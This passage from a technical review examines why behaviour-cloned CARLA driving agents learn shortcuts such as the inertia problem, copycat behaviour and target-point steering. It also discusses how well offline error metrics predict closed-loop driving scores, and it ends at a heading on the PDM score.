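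Real CARLA agents show this behaviour even when they do not receive the previous action. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a single camera image, the navigation command and the car's own speed. Speed is part of the ego status and strongly reflects what the driver has just been doing. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays still in the next frame, because most such frames come from the middle of a wait. The agents learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. They stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem.

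They measured inertia on NoCrash, a CARLA benchmark they designed, in which an episode fails if the car has a serious collision or runs out of time. They attributed a failure to inertia if the car had stood still for at least eight seconds before the time limit without trying to use the throttle. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data.

Their breakdown of failures suggests how large the effect is. On empty roads, in a town and weather that were not in the training data, an agent trained on 10 hours of driving succeeded in 91% of episodes and ran out of time in 4%. An agent trained on 100 hours succeeded in 55% and ran out of time in 42%. Extra caution at traffic lights does not seem to explain the difference, because the agent trained on 100 hours ran 78% of red lights, compared with 64% for the other agent. But timeouts are only a rough measure of inertia, and in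 the new town with familiar weather they fell from 13% to 8%.

Codevilla and colleagues suggest that more hours of ordinary driving data mostly repeat common behaviour, such as waiting, and add few new reactions to rare events. The correlation between being stopped and staying stopped therefore remains.

Chance also affects how an agent drives. Two of their agents differed only in their random training seed, yet one tended to run into other vehicles, while the other often stopped for no good reason and ran out of time. This is underspecification in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues, and inertia is one possible outcome.

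As a repair, Codevilla and colleagues trained the network to also estimate the car's speed from the camera image. This is meant to make it use visible signs of how fast it should go, such as free space ahead or a red light, and depend less on the speed measurement. With 10 hours of training data, the change raised the success rate in the new town and weather from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. They write that this is "not a final solution", which fits their results, since the agent that ran out of time in 42% of episodes already had the speed prediction.

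### Recovering the last action from images

A driver needs some information about motion, and a single image doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving. Several recent images do, but they also reveal what the agent itself has just done, so replacing the speed input with them still lets the network infer the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls the result the copycat problem, in which the network works out the expert's last action from the history and repeats it.

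They looked for it in six simulated robots whose policies received joint positions at two successive moments but no velocities. For each robot, they measured how well the previous nine actions alone predicted the next one. The cloned policies were more predictable than the expert for all six. For Hopper, the mean squared error of these predictions was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. The more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the worse it tended to perform. A walking robot fell over because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some clones trained for a running robot never started to move.

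The repair removes information about the previous action from the network's internal features. An encoder produces these features from the observations, and another part of the network turns them into an action. A separate network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from the features, while the encoder learns features that make this prediction fail. The adversary also receives the current action, so training does not push the encoder to remove information the two actions share. Otherwise, when the expert was braking a moment ago and is still braking, hiding the earlier braking would also hide the current braking. A further penalty discourages the encoder from passing on unnecessary information.

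Hopper's average reward rose from 293 to 1,086 (the expert's was 1,780), and the walking robot's rose from 592 to 1,296 (its expert's was 2,428). The intermediate result for Hopper, with the adversary but without the further penalty, bears directly on validation, because the error in predicting the expert on test data rose about tenfold while the reward more than doubled, from 293 to 683.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the method had not yet significantly improved performance with image inputs, which a driving agent needs.

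### Giving more weight to the moments of change

Most of the same researchers then tried a simpler repair, which keeps the network the same and changes how much each training frame counts. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) starts from a rough condition for when training produces a policy that copies the previous action. This happens if the share of frames in which the action changes unpredictably is smaller than the error of the policy that would drive best. In the stop-and-go example, the share is 0.5% and the error is 2%, so the condition holds. It is more likely to hold when the expert drives smoothly or the scene is hard to interpret, and both are true of city driving.

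The repair raises the error from copying the previous action. A small network first learns to predict each action from the previous actions alone. Where its error is large, something other than habit must have caused the expert's action, so those frames get more weight when the actual agent is trained. Suppose each change in the stop-and-go example gets ten times the weight of any other frame. Copying then has a weighted error of 10 / (199 + 10), or 4.8%. The agent that reads the traffic lights stays at 2% if its errors are spread evenly, so training now favors it.

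The CARLA experiment used the NoCrash benchmark with dense traffic. Agents with a history received the current image and the six before it, and all agents used the speed prediction of Codevilla and colleagues. The table gives the average percentage of successful episodes.

| Agent | Car's speed given | Car's speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Single image | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| History | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| History, adversarial removal | 35.7 | 27.4 |
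| History, DAgger with 120,000 expert labels | 35.2 | 28.3 |
| History, reweighted frames | 43.4 | 36.8 |

When the agents received their speed as an input, adding the history lowered their performance by almost ten points. Reweighting made up the loss but gave no clear advantage over using one image. When the researchers withheld the speed, the agents needed the history, and reweighting improved their performance with it by 11 points. So reweighting lets an agent use a history without much harm, but whether the history is worth including depends on the agent's other inputs.

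When given the speed, the reweighted agent predicted the expert better at moments when the expert's actions changed and slightly worse in other frames. Because there are many more of these other frames, its overall validation error was slightly higher, even though it drove better. When the weights were too large, the agent learned too little from ordinary frames and sometimes failed even to stay in its lane. Errors in the recorded actions could also cause trouble, because a random mistake by the expert looks just like an important change.

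*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) redesigns the network instead. One part receives the history and learns to predict only the change from the last action to the current one. Another part receives the current image and a summary from the first part, then chooses the action. In the stop-and-go example, the change is zero in 199 frames out of 200, and the last action doesn't indicate when it will be nonzero, so the first part has to use the images to predict that. Chuang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods in CARLA with the speed withheld, but note that their training objective does not guarantee the removal of all information about the last action.

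### Is causal confusion really the problem?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that this failure has little to do with causality. They attribute it to policy-induced shift, made worse because the agent's actions feed back into its inputs. A confounder, in the strict sense, is a hidden variable that influences both the input and the action. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the preceding state and action influence both, but they are not hidden because the recordings contain them. Behaviour cloning would find the right policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent the expert. When the data or the network falls short of this, the remaining errors are concentrated in the frames where the most convenient cue is wrong.

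Spencer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of problem. In the easy kind, the network can represent the expert exactly, so ε can fall to zero and there are no errors to compound. In the hard kind, the network cannot represent the expert exactly, and the agent reaches situations that the expert never visits. Only an expert who labels those situations can then prevent the extra cost of behaviour cloning from growing quadratically with T. In the intermediate kind, which they think is common in practice, the network is also imperfect, but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally. If the agent visits no situation more than C times as often as the expert does, the extra cost is at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. With C = 20, u = 1 and the earlier values of T and ε, this limit is 2 instead of 10. They propose to reduce the extra cost further, without new labels from the expert,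 by running the agent in a simulator and giving more weight to the recorded situations it visits most.

As evidence, Spencer and colleagues show that plain behaviour cloning does well on standard benchmarks. With 25 demonstrations, it scored 3,258 on Hopper, where the expert scored 3,554, and it roughly matched the expert on several other tasks. They also repeated some earlier experiments, including those of de Haan and colleagues, with better optimization and different networks, and report reasonable results. However, these benchmarks are mostly of the easy kind, as they complain, so the results show that cloning can work but provide little evidence about why it fails in traffic.

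The brake light example partly supports their view. In the first frame of every recorded stop, the pedestrian is there but the light is still off, so a network that also got those frames right could not be relying on the light. A Hopper result from de Haan and colleagues also supports it. The extra input made no significant difference when they used a training method that lets the policy act in the environment. The misleading cue seems to cause harm only when the training data leave out the situations the agent itself gets into.

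But shift alone does not explain which policies fail. The two versions of Pong had the same network, demonstrations and feedback, yet the policy with the smaller validation loss earned the smaller reward. Explaining this requires knowing which cue each policy uses. Spencer and colleagues agree that learners come to rely on features that predict the expert well but shift strongly. As long as the agent can see everything that matters to the expert, the two sides disagree mostly about whether to call this "causal". Their repairs are also similar, since both give some recorded frames more weight than others.

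The difference matters when the expert sees something the agent cannot, as CARLA's privileged experts often do. Spencer and colleagues concede that the causal account is right in such cases and that even unlimited recordings would not help. Suppose a pedestrian is hidden behind a parked van and the expert brakes. The agent's camera shows an empty road, and the only sign of the pedestrian is that the car is already slowing down. Low speed therefore predicts more braking, however many such recordings the agent learns from. This cue is useless when the agent itself is driving, because its own speed contains no information about anyone behind a van. The CARLA experiments do not show how much of the inertia problem comes from hidden causes and how much comes from the rarity of changes between stopping and going.

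*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) develops an imitation method for experts who can see variables missing from the data, and proves a limit on how far the imitator can fall short. The method was tested on simulated ticket pricing and robot control, but not on driving. Until such methods work with camera images, reweighting can help only where the recordings show what the expert was reacting to. Where they don't, the agent needs an expert to label the situations it encounters, or an expert that reacts only to what the agent's sensors can detect.

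## Which shortcuts have been found in CARLA agents?

In the inertia problem, agents relied on their own speed as a cue for how to drive. Researchers have since found CARLA agents that rely on the navigation hint, a row of traffic cones, the angle of the car or the speed limit. In the recordings, each of these cues was correlated with good driving, usually because of how the expert or the traffic around it was programmed.

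### Steering towards the target point

By 2022, the best CARLA agents completed most of their routes, which were about 1.5 kilometres long, even though their training data contained almost no recoveries from steering mistakes. The theory of compounding error would suggest a worse result. Jaeger and colleagues noticed that all of these agents received target points, whereas older, less successful agents received only a command such as "turn right".

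To test whether the hint made the difference, they trained TransFuser with each kind. They also trained a version with commands on shifted and rotated camera views, a common way to teach an agent to recover. Each figure below is an average over three training seeds, on 16 routes in two towns that were not in the training data.

| Navigation hint | Shifted views in training | Route completion (%) | Driving score | Route deviations per km |
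|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | No | 56 | 32 | 0.86 |
| Command | Yes | 54 | 35 | 0.99 |
| Target point | No | 84 | 39 | 0.00 |

A route deviation means the car took a wrong turn or strayed more than 30 metres from its lane. Neither happened with target points.

Jaeger and colleagues then forced the car out of its lane, and the network predicted waypoints towards the nearest target point, although the training data contained no such situation. When they steered the car onto the sidewalk, agents given target points drove back to the lane, while the version given commands got stuck on the sidewalk.

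The agents learned to head for the next target point because the expert's path passes through every one. This shortcut is useful because a car that has drifted returns to the centre of its lane at the next target point. Its steering errors therefore don't keep building up, and a mistake causes a few seconds of bad driving instead of affecting the rest of the route.

The rule fails when the next target point lies beyond a bend. Suppose a street turns at a right angle, with the car 15 metres before the corner and the target point 15 metres after it. The straight line between them passes 10.6 metres from the corner, or about three lane widths. Jaeger and colleagues found that TransFuser and another agent, TCP, cut bends like this at night in a town they had not been trained on, and drove into the opposing lane. TransFuser also predicts a map of the road around the car as a side task. The map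 was quite accurate in this scene, but the agent's waypoints followed the target point instead of the road.

In ordinary driving, steering toward the target points is hard to distinguish from following the road, because both usually require turning the wheel the same way. On the test routes, the final, repaired agent steered to the same side as the target point 92% of the time, and the expert did so 93% of the time. The researchers could tell the two behaviors apart only by displacing the car or by looking at bends where the target point was far away.

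### How closed-loop scores rewarded the shortcut

Driving scores on the CARLA Leaderboard rose from under 20 to over 70 in two years, and Jaeger and colleagues consider the pull towards target points critical to that progress. On Longest6, the best publicly available agent given commands instead of target points completed 48% of its routes on average and had a driving score of 21. Earlier agents given target points completed 70 to 93% and scored 33 to 58. These agents differ in many other ways, so the TransFuser experiment is better evidence. The driving score rose by seven points in that experiment, but this effect is less certain because scores varied about as much between training seeds.

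A second experiment used AIM, a simpler agent with a camera and no LiDAR. Replacing commands with target points raised its route completion from 50% to 86%, but its driving score stayed about the same (27 and 26), probably because a car that gets further has more chances to collide, and each collision lowers the score. So the shortcut improves route completion, but whether it also improves the driving score depends on how well the agent handles traffic.

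Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested the shortcut on its own with a car that used none of its sensors, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered only towards the target point. It scored 48.57 on ten Bench2Drive routes, within five points of UniAD and VAD.

An agent that relies on navigation hints also depends on how the benchmark produces them. In the Bench2Drive training data, the target point is typically 4.94 metres ahead of the car. During UniAD's test it was typically 64.6 metres ahead, because the test program uses a sparser version of the route. The navigation command comes from the same point, so "turn right" can arrive too early and change to "straight" when the car reaches the junction. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues first stopped the controller from overriding the steering. When they then made the test hints more like those in training, UniAD's score rose from 19.76 to 26.06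 and VAD's from 52.49 to 59.32. These gains are uncertain because they come from only ten routes.

### Repairing the steering

Jaeger and colleagues traced part of the problem to a step inside TransFuser. The network converts its sensor data into an 8 by 8 grid of features, in which each cell describes part of the area around the car. The original design averaged all 64 cells before predicting waypoints, which kept some information about what was in the scene but made it hard to recover where it was. The target point was a much easier cue to use because it was given as exact coordinates.

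They replaced the averaging with a transformer decoder. For each waypoint, it computes a weighted combination of the cells (called attention), and each cell carries a code for its position. The network can therefore give more weight to the cells that show where the road bends. Collisions with static objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Static objects such as poles stood only outside the lanes in this version of CARLA, so this rate reflects how often the car left the road.

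The second change was to add shifted views to the training data. While the expert drove, a second camera on its car moved up to one metre sideways and turned up to 5 degrees, at random. This camera supplied the network's input half the time, and the target was still the expert's path along the lane. If the camera was one metre too far to the right, the path lay one metre to the left. This teaches the network to use the view of the road to correct a drift. Static collisions fell further, to 0.10 per kilometre, and the driving score reached 49, up from 39 before either change.

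Shifted views did not help the version with commands, which still averaged its features. Perhaps a network can learn to correct its position only if it keeps information about where the road is, but the experiment does not test this directly.

*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) reports a similar benefit for an agent with several cameras. Its method shifts and rotates the coordinate system in which the network represents the scene, rather than moving the cameras. Without this step, the agent hit static objects or left its lane 0.314 times per route instead of 0.055, and its driving score fell from 82.6 to 66.6. Its average error on recorded driving hardly changed, from 1.43 to 1.47 metres, so an open-loop test would barely have revealed the problem.

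### Averaging between possible speeds

Jaeger and colleagues found another bias, which affects speed and sometimes makes driving safer. Their expert always aimed for 29, 18, 7 or 0 kilometres per hour. TransFuser learned from this expert, but its waypoints implied speeds across the whole range from 0 to 29.

The cause is that the network must commit to a single set of waypoints even when the expert might do either of two things. Suppose a traffic light is green but may change. Half a second later, the expert is either 4 metres further on or still in the same place, and the probability that it stays is p. If the network predicts a position x metres ahead, its expected error is

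p·x + (1 − p)(4 − x).

At p = 0.5 this equals 2 metres for every x between 0 and 4, so the loss is no higher for a position in between than for either extreme. At other values of p, one of the two extremes is best. But a network's output tends to change gradually between similar scenes, so it will probably pass through the positions in between when p is close to 0.5. The car therefore slows down when the network is unsure. In one example, TransFuser slowed down because a cyclist might cut in, so it could stop in time when the cyclist did.

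To see how much this helped, Jaeger and colleagues changed the network to predict a path for steering and, independently, a probability for each of the four speeds.

| What determines the speed | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per km | Static collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 49 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| The most likely of the four speeds | 40 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| An average of the four, weighted by probability | 50 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

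Always choosing the most likely speed removed the accidental caution, and collisions with vehicles rose by almost 80%. Averaging the possible speeds, weighted by their probabilities, restored most of that caution. For example, if the network gives 29 kilometres per hour a probability of 70% and stopping a probability of 30%, the car aims for about 20 kilometres per hour.

This cautious bias is a side effect of the agent's output format, whereas target-point steering comes from following a misleading cue. The caution is unreliable because nobody chose how much the car should slow down. Steering also suffers, because when the car stops, all its waypoints fall on the same spot and no longer indicate a direction.

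### Editing the scene for PlanT 2.0

Finding out which object a camera-based agent reacts to is hard, because removing the object means producing new camera images and LiDAR scans. Gerstenecker and colleagues avoided this in *PlanT 2.0* by studying a privileged agent. PlanT 2.0 receives a list of nearby objects with their type, position, size, orientation and speed, so to move a traffic cone, they only had to change its entry in the list. The agent also receives a coarse road map, the next 20 metres of the route and the speed limit, but not its own speed. From these inputs it predicts a path for steering and waypoints for the next two seconds, which set the speed.

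This agent does very well on the usual benchmarks. It scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive and 74.7 on Longest6 v2, slightly above the 73 scored on Longest6 v2 by PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert it learned from.

In the experiments, the researchers froze a scene at one moment, changed something in it, and recorded the path and speed the network predicted. This shows what the network responds to, but not whether it would have corrected itself a moment later. Most of the results are also examples from a few scenes, so they do not show how often each failure occurs on the road.

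**Traffic cones.** Besides ignoring roadworks without cones, PlanT 2.0 reacted to roadworks that were not in its way. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the obstacle to the opposite lane, the agent still planned a detour as if its own lane were blocked. It also changed its path when the obstacle was beside the road. They later confirmed in closed-loop tests for *Fail2Drive* that the agent is sensitive to cones.

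This was enough in training because CARLA's roadworks always have the same design and the expert, PDM-Lite, passes them with the same manoeuvre each time. According to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger et al., 2024), PDM-Lite gets past such obstacles by shifting the section of the route where the scenario will take place towards the next lane. A network trained on the expert's recordings can reproduce the manoeuvre by recognizing the cones, without working out whether there is enough space to pass. In addition, PlanT 2.0's input included static objects only if they belonged to roadworks, so the agent had no experience of harmless ones.

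Bench2Drive does not seem to require much understanding of the road either. The agent scored 93.3 without the road map in its input and 92.4 with it, a difference well within the variation between training seeds.

TransFuser++, the repaired version of TransFuser, had a related problem after Zimmerlin and colleagues trained it on PDM-Lite's driving. At roadworks on a two-way street, it waited for a gap in the oncoming traffic and pulled out correctly. While the camera showed the cones, it planned to return to its own lane. Once they were out of view, it planned to stay in the oncoming lane, where it often collided. The LiDAR still detected the cones, so the network seems to have relied too heavily on the camera.

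To pass an obstacle on a two-way street, a driver has to wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic, but the agent used its car's own angle as a shortcut. Gerstenecker and colleagues took four scenes in which oncoming vehicles made passing unsafe and gradually rotated the agent's car. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the predicted speed suddenly rose to that of normal driving, although the traffic had not changed.

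PDM-Lite starts to pull out only when the road is free, and the dataset contains only successful attempts. In the recordings, the relationship is therefore

gap in traffic → expert pulls out → car is at an angle

gap in traffic → expert keeps driving

When the expert's car was at an angle, the way was reliably clear, but the angle did not cause the expert to keep driving. This is the same kind of causal confusion as with the brake light. The agent's angle results from its own earlier decision to pull out, so once it has started, it treats the angle as a reason to continue. If it has misjudged the gap, it is unlikely to stop.

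PlanT 2.0's training data included slightly shifted and rotated positions, and Gerstenecker and colleagues report that these reduced the effect. These examples break the correlation because they include cars that are at an angle but should still wait. In Jaeger and colleagues' experiments, such rotations went up to 5 degrees. If PlanT 2.0's training data used a similar range, that would help explain why the agent became unreliable only at larger angles.

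In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the agent. Before the car had moved, PlanT 2.0 already predicted that the agent would slow down. The training targets encourage this because they show where the expert will be over the next two seconds. If the expert brakes one second from now, the target already includes the braking, so the network must learn to predict it from the current scene. The arrangement of parked cars is unique to this scenario, which makes it a reliable cue.

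In CARLA, when the parked car pulls out depends partly on the speed of the agent's car. If the agent brakes too early, the parked car waits longer, and the agent gets closer to it before it pulls out than the expert ever did. Gerstenecker and colleagues recreated this by moving the agent's car forward in a frozen scene. Down to about 6 metres, the predicted speed fell as the agent got closer, as it should. Below 6 metres, the predicted speed was 36 kilometres per hour, which would take the agent into the path of the car about to pull out. In the recordings, a car still parked at that distance was probably one the expert could safely drive past.

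This failure is a clear case of policy-induced shift. The agent brakes early, which delays the other car and creates a situation where the agent's cue no longer works. The expert would not get into that situation on the same route.

**The speed limit.** In a scene with a pedestrian crossing the road, the researchers set the speed limit to 50, 100 and 120 kilometres per hour. The higher the limit, the closer to the pedestrian the agent planned to stop. The network seems to use the limit to estimate the car's speed, since a faster car needs a longer distance to brake. This estimate is wrong when the car is well below the limit, and a slow car might then stop braking, or even accelerate, to match the braking pattern the network associates with that limit.

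Gerstenecker and colleagues left out the car's actual speed because including it made the agent drive worse in early experiments, which they attribute to causal confusion. But the agent still needed its speed to plan braking, so it learned to use a less accurate substitute. Removing a misleading input can therefore lead to a new shortcut if the agent also needed information from that input.

**Copied paths and missing experience.** Some of the agent's other failures involve no misleading cue. PDM-Lite, the expert that PlanT 2.0 learned from, always changes lanes along nearly the same curve. PlanT 2.0 reproduced that curve even when its car was so close to the obstacle that the path went through it. It also scraped obstacles by returning to its lane too early, because the expert had passed them so closely that a small error in the copied path was enough for a collision. After a crash, the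 agent usually just tried to keep driving, because the recordings contain no crashes. In CARLA this can improve the score if the car pushes free and finishes the route.

Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that results from a privileged agent may not apply to agents with cameras. They argue that most should, because the causes lie in the expert and the scenarios, which both kinds of agent share. This is plausible, but a camera-based network might rely on other cues instead, such as the texture of a warning sign. On the other hand, PlanT 2.0 received the exact position of every cone and vehicle, so its mistakes can't be due to poor perception.

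### Labels, weights and repeated routes

Other choices in preparing the data can also encourage shortcuts. The TransFuser++ agent of Zimmerlin and colleagues chose its speed from eight classes, and the usual training method gave rare classes more weight. Standing still was the most common class, so it had a weight of 0.29, compared with 4.76 for driving at 16 metres per second. Much of the standing-still data came from waiting at red lights, but it also included brief stops for pedestrians and stop signs. Because of the low weight, the network could ignore those stops with little increase in its training loss. Removing the weights raised the driving score from 82 to 85.

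Zimmerlin and colleagues instead removed many of the uninformative frames, keeping every frame in which the expert's target speed or path changed noticeably and 14% of the others. This halved the dataset without lowering the score. Like the reweighting method of Wen and colleagues, it gives more weight to moments when the expert's behaviour changes. Weighting by speed class cannot do this, because a stop for a pedestrian and a long wait at a red light belong to the same class.

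*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* reports that parked vehicles have no labels in all but two towns of the official Bench2Drive training data. An agent that learns to detect vehicles as a side task may therefore learn to treat stationary and moving cars as different things. The paper also warns that agents trained on a small set of fixed routes can learn where a scenario takes place, or how far into the route it starts. Its alternative is a program that places scenarios at many locations and varies the distances, with more than 100,000 possible combinations. Both suspicions are reasonable, but the paper does not identify an agent that uses either cue.

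### Experts that see and know too much

Several of these shortcuts arise because the expert has information that the agent lacks. Zimmerlin and colleagues found a simple example in how the expert PDM-Lite brakes for pedestrians. By default it slowed early, often while a parked vehicle still hid the pedestrian. They changed its settings so that it braked later and harder, stopping about 4 metres from the pedestrian, who was by then clearly visible. Agents trained on the new recordings hit pedestrians about a quarter as often, although the expert's collision rate had not changed.

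The expert's early braking taught the agents to brake without showing them why, and meant the recordings rarely showed a car driving at speed towards a visible pedestrian. In one night-time scene, TransFuser++ could see a pedestrian only once its headlights reached them. The expert would already have been braking by then, so the agent had probably never learned how to react.

In *LEAD*, Nguyen and colleagues examined such mismatches more systematically. They distinguish mismatches in what the expert and the agent can see, how precisely each knows it, and how much each knows about the intended route.

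Nguyen and colleagues changed the expert, PDM-Lite, so that it relied less on things the agent can't see. It ignored road users outside the agent's camera view, taking darkness and weather into account, and considered only traffic lights that the camera could show. Since the agent doesn't always see speed limit signs, the expert also no longer drove faster than the surrounding traffic typically does.

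The new expert braked for visible hazards nearby even if it had not predicted a collision, to allow for the agent's less precise information about other vehicles. It drove more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and when turning across traffic it treated oncoming vehicles as larger than they were.

The last difference is that the expert follows a detailed route, whereas the agent receives one point on it, called the target point. Nguyen and colleagues found that TransFuser++ still steered too strongly towards this point, despite the 2023 improvements. If the point was in the next lane, the agent headed straight for it and ignored obstacles and other vehicles. If the point was behind the car, as can happen in a roundabout, the planned path became unusable.

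They blamed a small component at the end of the network, which adjusted the path after the transformer decoder had finished. This component received the target point directly but had little capacity for information about the scene. Nguyen and colleagues removed it and gave the target point to the decoder together with the sensor features. They then added the previous and next target points to show the agent where the route was going. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it, and the figures are driving scores averaged over three training seeds.

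| Version | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ trained on PDM-Lite | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Trained on the new expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point processed together with the scene | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |

The first improvement came from the recordings alone, since the network and the amount of data stayed the same. The new expert drove about as well as the old one (both scored 73 on Longest6 v2 and about 97 on Bench2Drive), but its driving was easier to copy. Nguyen and colleagues changed what the expert could see and how cautiously it drove at the same time, so the result doesn't show which change mattered more.

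The new recordings added 11.5 points on Longest6 v2 but only 1.4 on Bench2Drive, where routes are much shorter and mistakes have less time to accumulate. Someone who tested only on Bench2Drive could easily have concluded that the expert hardly mattered.

Extra target points do not help every agent. Zimmerlin and colleagues earlier gave TransFuser++ two target points instead of one, and its score fell from 85 to 82. *LEAD* added the extra points after changing the network, which may be why they helped, but their effect on Longest6 v2 was small compared with the variation between seeds.

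Weakening the shortcut made most kinds of infraction less frequent, but route deviations increased because the agent no longer steered back as strongly toward the target point after leaving its route. The shortcut had compensated for the agent's lack of recovery skills, and the recordings still contained few examples of how to recover.

With more data and sensors and a larger network, the final agent scored 95.2 on Bench2Drive, close to the expert's 96.8. But its success rate was 86.8%, compared with the expert's 96.6%, and it scored 62 on Longest6 v2, where the expert scored 73. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to compounding errors and the agent's inability to recover after leaving the route. They suggest training the agent while it drives, for example with DAgger or reinforcement learning.

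### The cases side by side

The table includes waypoint averaging for comparison, although it involves no misleading cue.

| What the agent follows | Why it worked in training | Where it fails | How researchers exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target point | The expert's path passes through every target point | The point lies beyond a bend, or an obstacle is in the way | Jaeger and colleagues replaced target points with commands and forced the car out of its lane |
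| A compromise between possible speeds | It keeps the prediction error low when the expert might do either of two things | The car stops and its waypoints no longer give a direction | Jaeger and colleagues predicted path and speed separately |
| Traffic cones | Roadworks always had cones, and the expert always made the same detour | The cones are outside the agent's lane, or the roadworks have none | Gerstenecker and colleagues moved and removed objects in frozen scenes |
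| The car's own angle | The expert pulled out only when the road was clear | The car is at an angle while traffic is approaching | Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the car in frozen scenes |
| The arrangement of parked cars | The same arrangement came before every cut-in | The agent brakes early, which delays the other car | Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the agent's car closer in a frozen scene |
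| The speed limit | It indicated roughly how fast the expert was driving | The car is travelling well below the limit | Gerstenecker and colleagues changed the limit in a frozen scene |
| Signs that accompany a hazard only the expert can detect | The expert braked before the hazard was visible to the agent | The agent has to react when the hazard comes into view | Zimmerlin and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues changed the expert and retrained the agent |

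## How well do offline scores predict closed-loop driving?

To measure how well an offline score predicts driving, researchers test many agents both offline and in closed loop, then compute the correlation coefficient between the two sets of results. Its absolute value is 1 if the results lie exactly on a straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. An offline error should fall as driving improves, so its correlation with driving quality should be negative, but researchers often leave out the minus sign. Published values range from about 0.2 to 0.9, and much of that variation comes from which agents the researchers compared.

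### Equal errors, different driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) made an early comparison of offline scores and closed-loop driving in CARLA in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, a year before their work on the inertia problem. They trained 45 models on between 0.2 and 80 hours of driving and varied the cameras, network depth, loss function and other settings. The models predicted only the steering angle, while the expert program supplied the throttle and brake. Each driving test consisted of 25 trips through a town with traffic. The main results come from a town and weather absent from the training data, and they exclude the half of the models with the worst offline scores.

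The usual offline measure, mean squared steering error on images from a forward-facing camera, had a correlation of only 0.39 with success rate. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the validation data included moments where a random disturbance had pushed the expert off course, and to 0.77 when the data also included images from two side cameras. The side cameras face 30 degrees left and right, so they show roughly what the agent would see after turning away from the expert's path, a view that ordinary recordings rarely include.

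Changing the error measure also helped, even with the single camera. Absolute error reached 0.61. Quantized classification error, which sorts steering into left, straight and right and counts the frames in the wrong class, reached 0.65. Thresholded relative error, which counts the frames where the error exceeds a set fraction of the expert's steering angle, reached 0.64. Giving more weight to errors at high speed did not help, and neither did summing errors over consecutive frames.

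Models with similar average errors can drive very differently. Two models had the same squared error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 1 of its 25 trips and the other completed 14. Codevilla and colleagues looked closely at another pair with similar errors. Both models often deviated from the expert's steering, and their predictions looked much alike, except that one made a large, brief error in a turn. Such an error barely changes an average over hours of recordings, but that model crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The other model completed most of its trips.

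The researchers also chose between versions of an agent, as a developer would. In 12 such choices, the model with the lowest squared error drove best 6 times, and the model with the lowest thresholded relative error did so 10 times.

Some of the mismatch comes from the driving tests themselves. The share of the distance that a model covered correlated at only 0.44 with the kilometres it drove between infractions, so it is mathematically impossible for any offline score to correlate above about 0.85 with both.

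### Weighting errors by uncertainty

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison on the harder Longest6 benchmark. They tested 82 variants of TransFuser with different image networks, sensors and amounts of training. The two measures that had done best in 2018 did much worse. Quantized classification error had a correlation of 0.22 with the driving score, and thresholded relative error had a correlation of 0.56. One reason may be that these agents also controlled their own speed, in dense traffic, so more could go wrong besides steering.

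Aich and colleagues suspected that agents fail mostly in situations where they are unsure what to do, so they gave errors in those situations more weight. Their uncertainty-weighted error is

UWE = Σₜ βₜ · E[uᵢ^γ · Lₜ(aᵢ, âᵢ)].

Here aᵢ is the expert's action in frame i, âᵢ is the agent's prediction, and Lₜ is an error measure, such as absolute or squared error. E is the average over all frames. The weights βₜ set how much each error measure counts, and the exponent γ sets how much uncertainty counts.

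The researchers compute the uncertainty uᵢ with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and is normally used only in training. They leave it on after training, run the same frame through the network several times and take the variance of the predictions. If the predictions hardly differ, the frame gets a low weight.

Suppose a recording has nine easy frames, each with an uncertainty of 0.1, and one difficult frame with an uncertainty of 1. One agent has an error of 0.2 in every frame. Another has an error of 0.1 in each easy frame and 1.1 in the difficult one. Both have an average error of 0.2. With γ = 1 and a single error measure, their weighted errors are 0.038 and 0.119, so the second agent's weighted error is about three times as high.

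This measure had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, 0.08 higher than the best earlier measure. Estimating uncertainty from the disagreement between several networks, instead of from dropout, raised the correlation to 0.80. Applying one model's uncertainty weights to all the others still gave a correlation of 0.67 or 0.73. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding the difficult frames, and less from measuring each agent's own uncertainty.

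The 0.69 may somewhat overstate the correlation. Aich and colleagues optimized the weights βₜ, and if they used the same 82 variants to do it, the result is partly a fit to those variants. They also created some variants by leaving dropout on while the agent drove, which added weaker drivers to the sample. A wider range of ability makes a correlation easier to find, and Codevilla and colleagues had narrowed their range by removing the worst half. In small real-world tests with a radio-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza, the unweighted error predicted the driving score better than the weighted error did.

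### The PDM score

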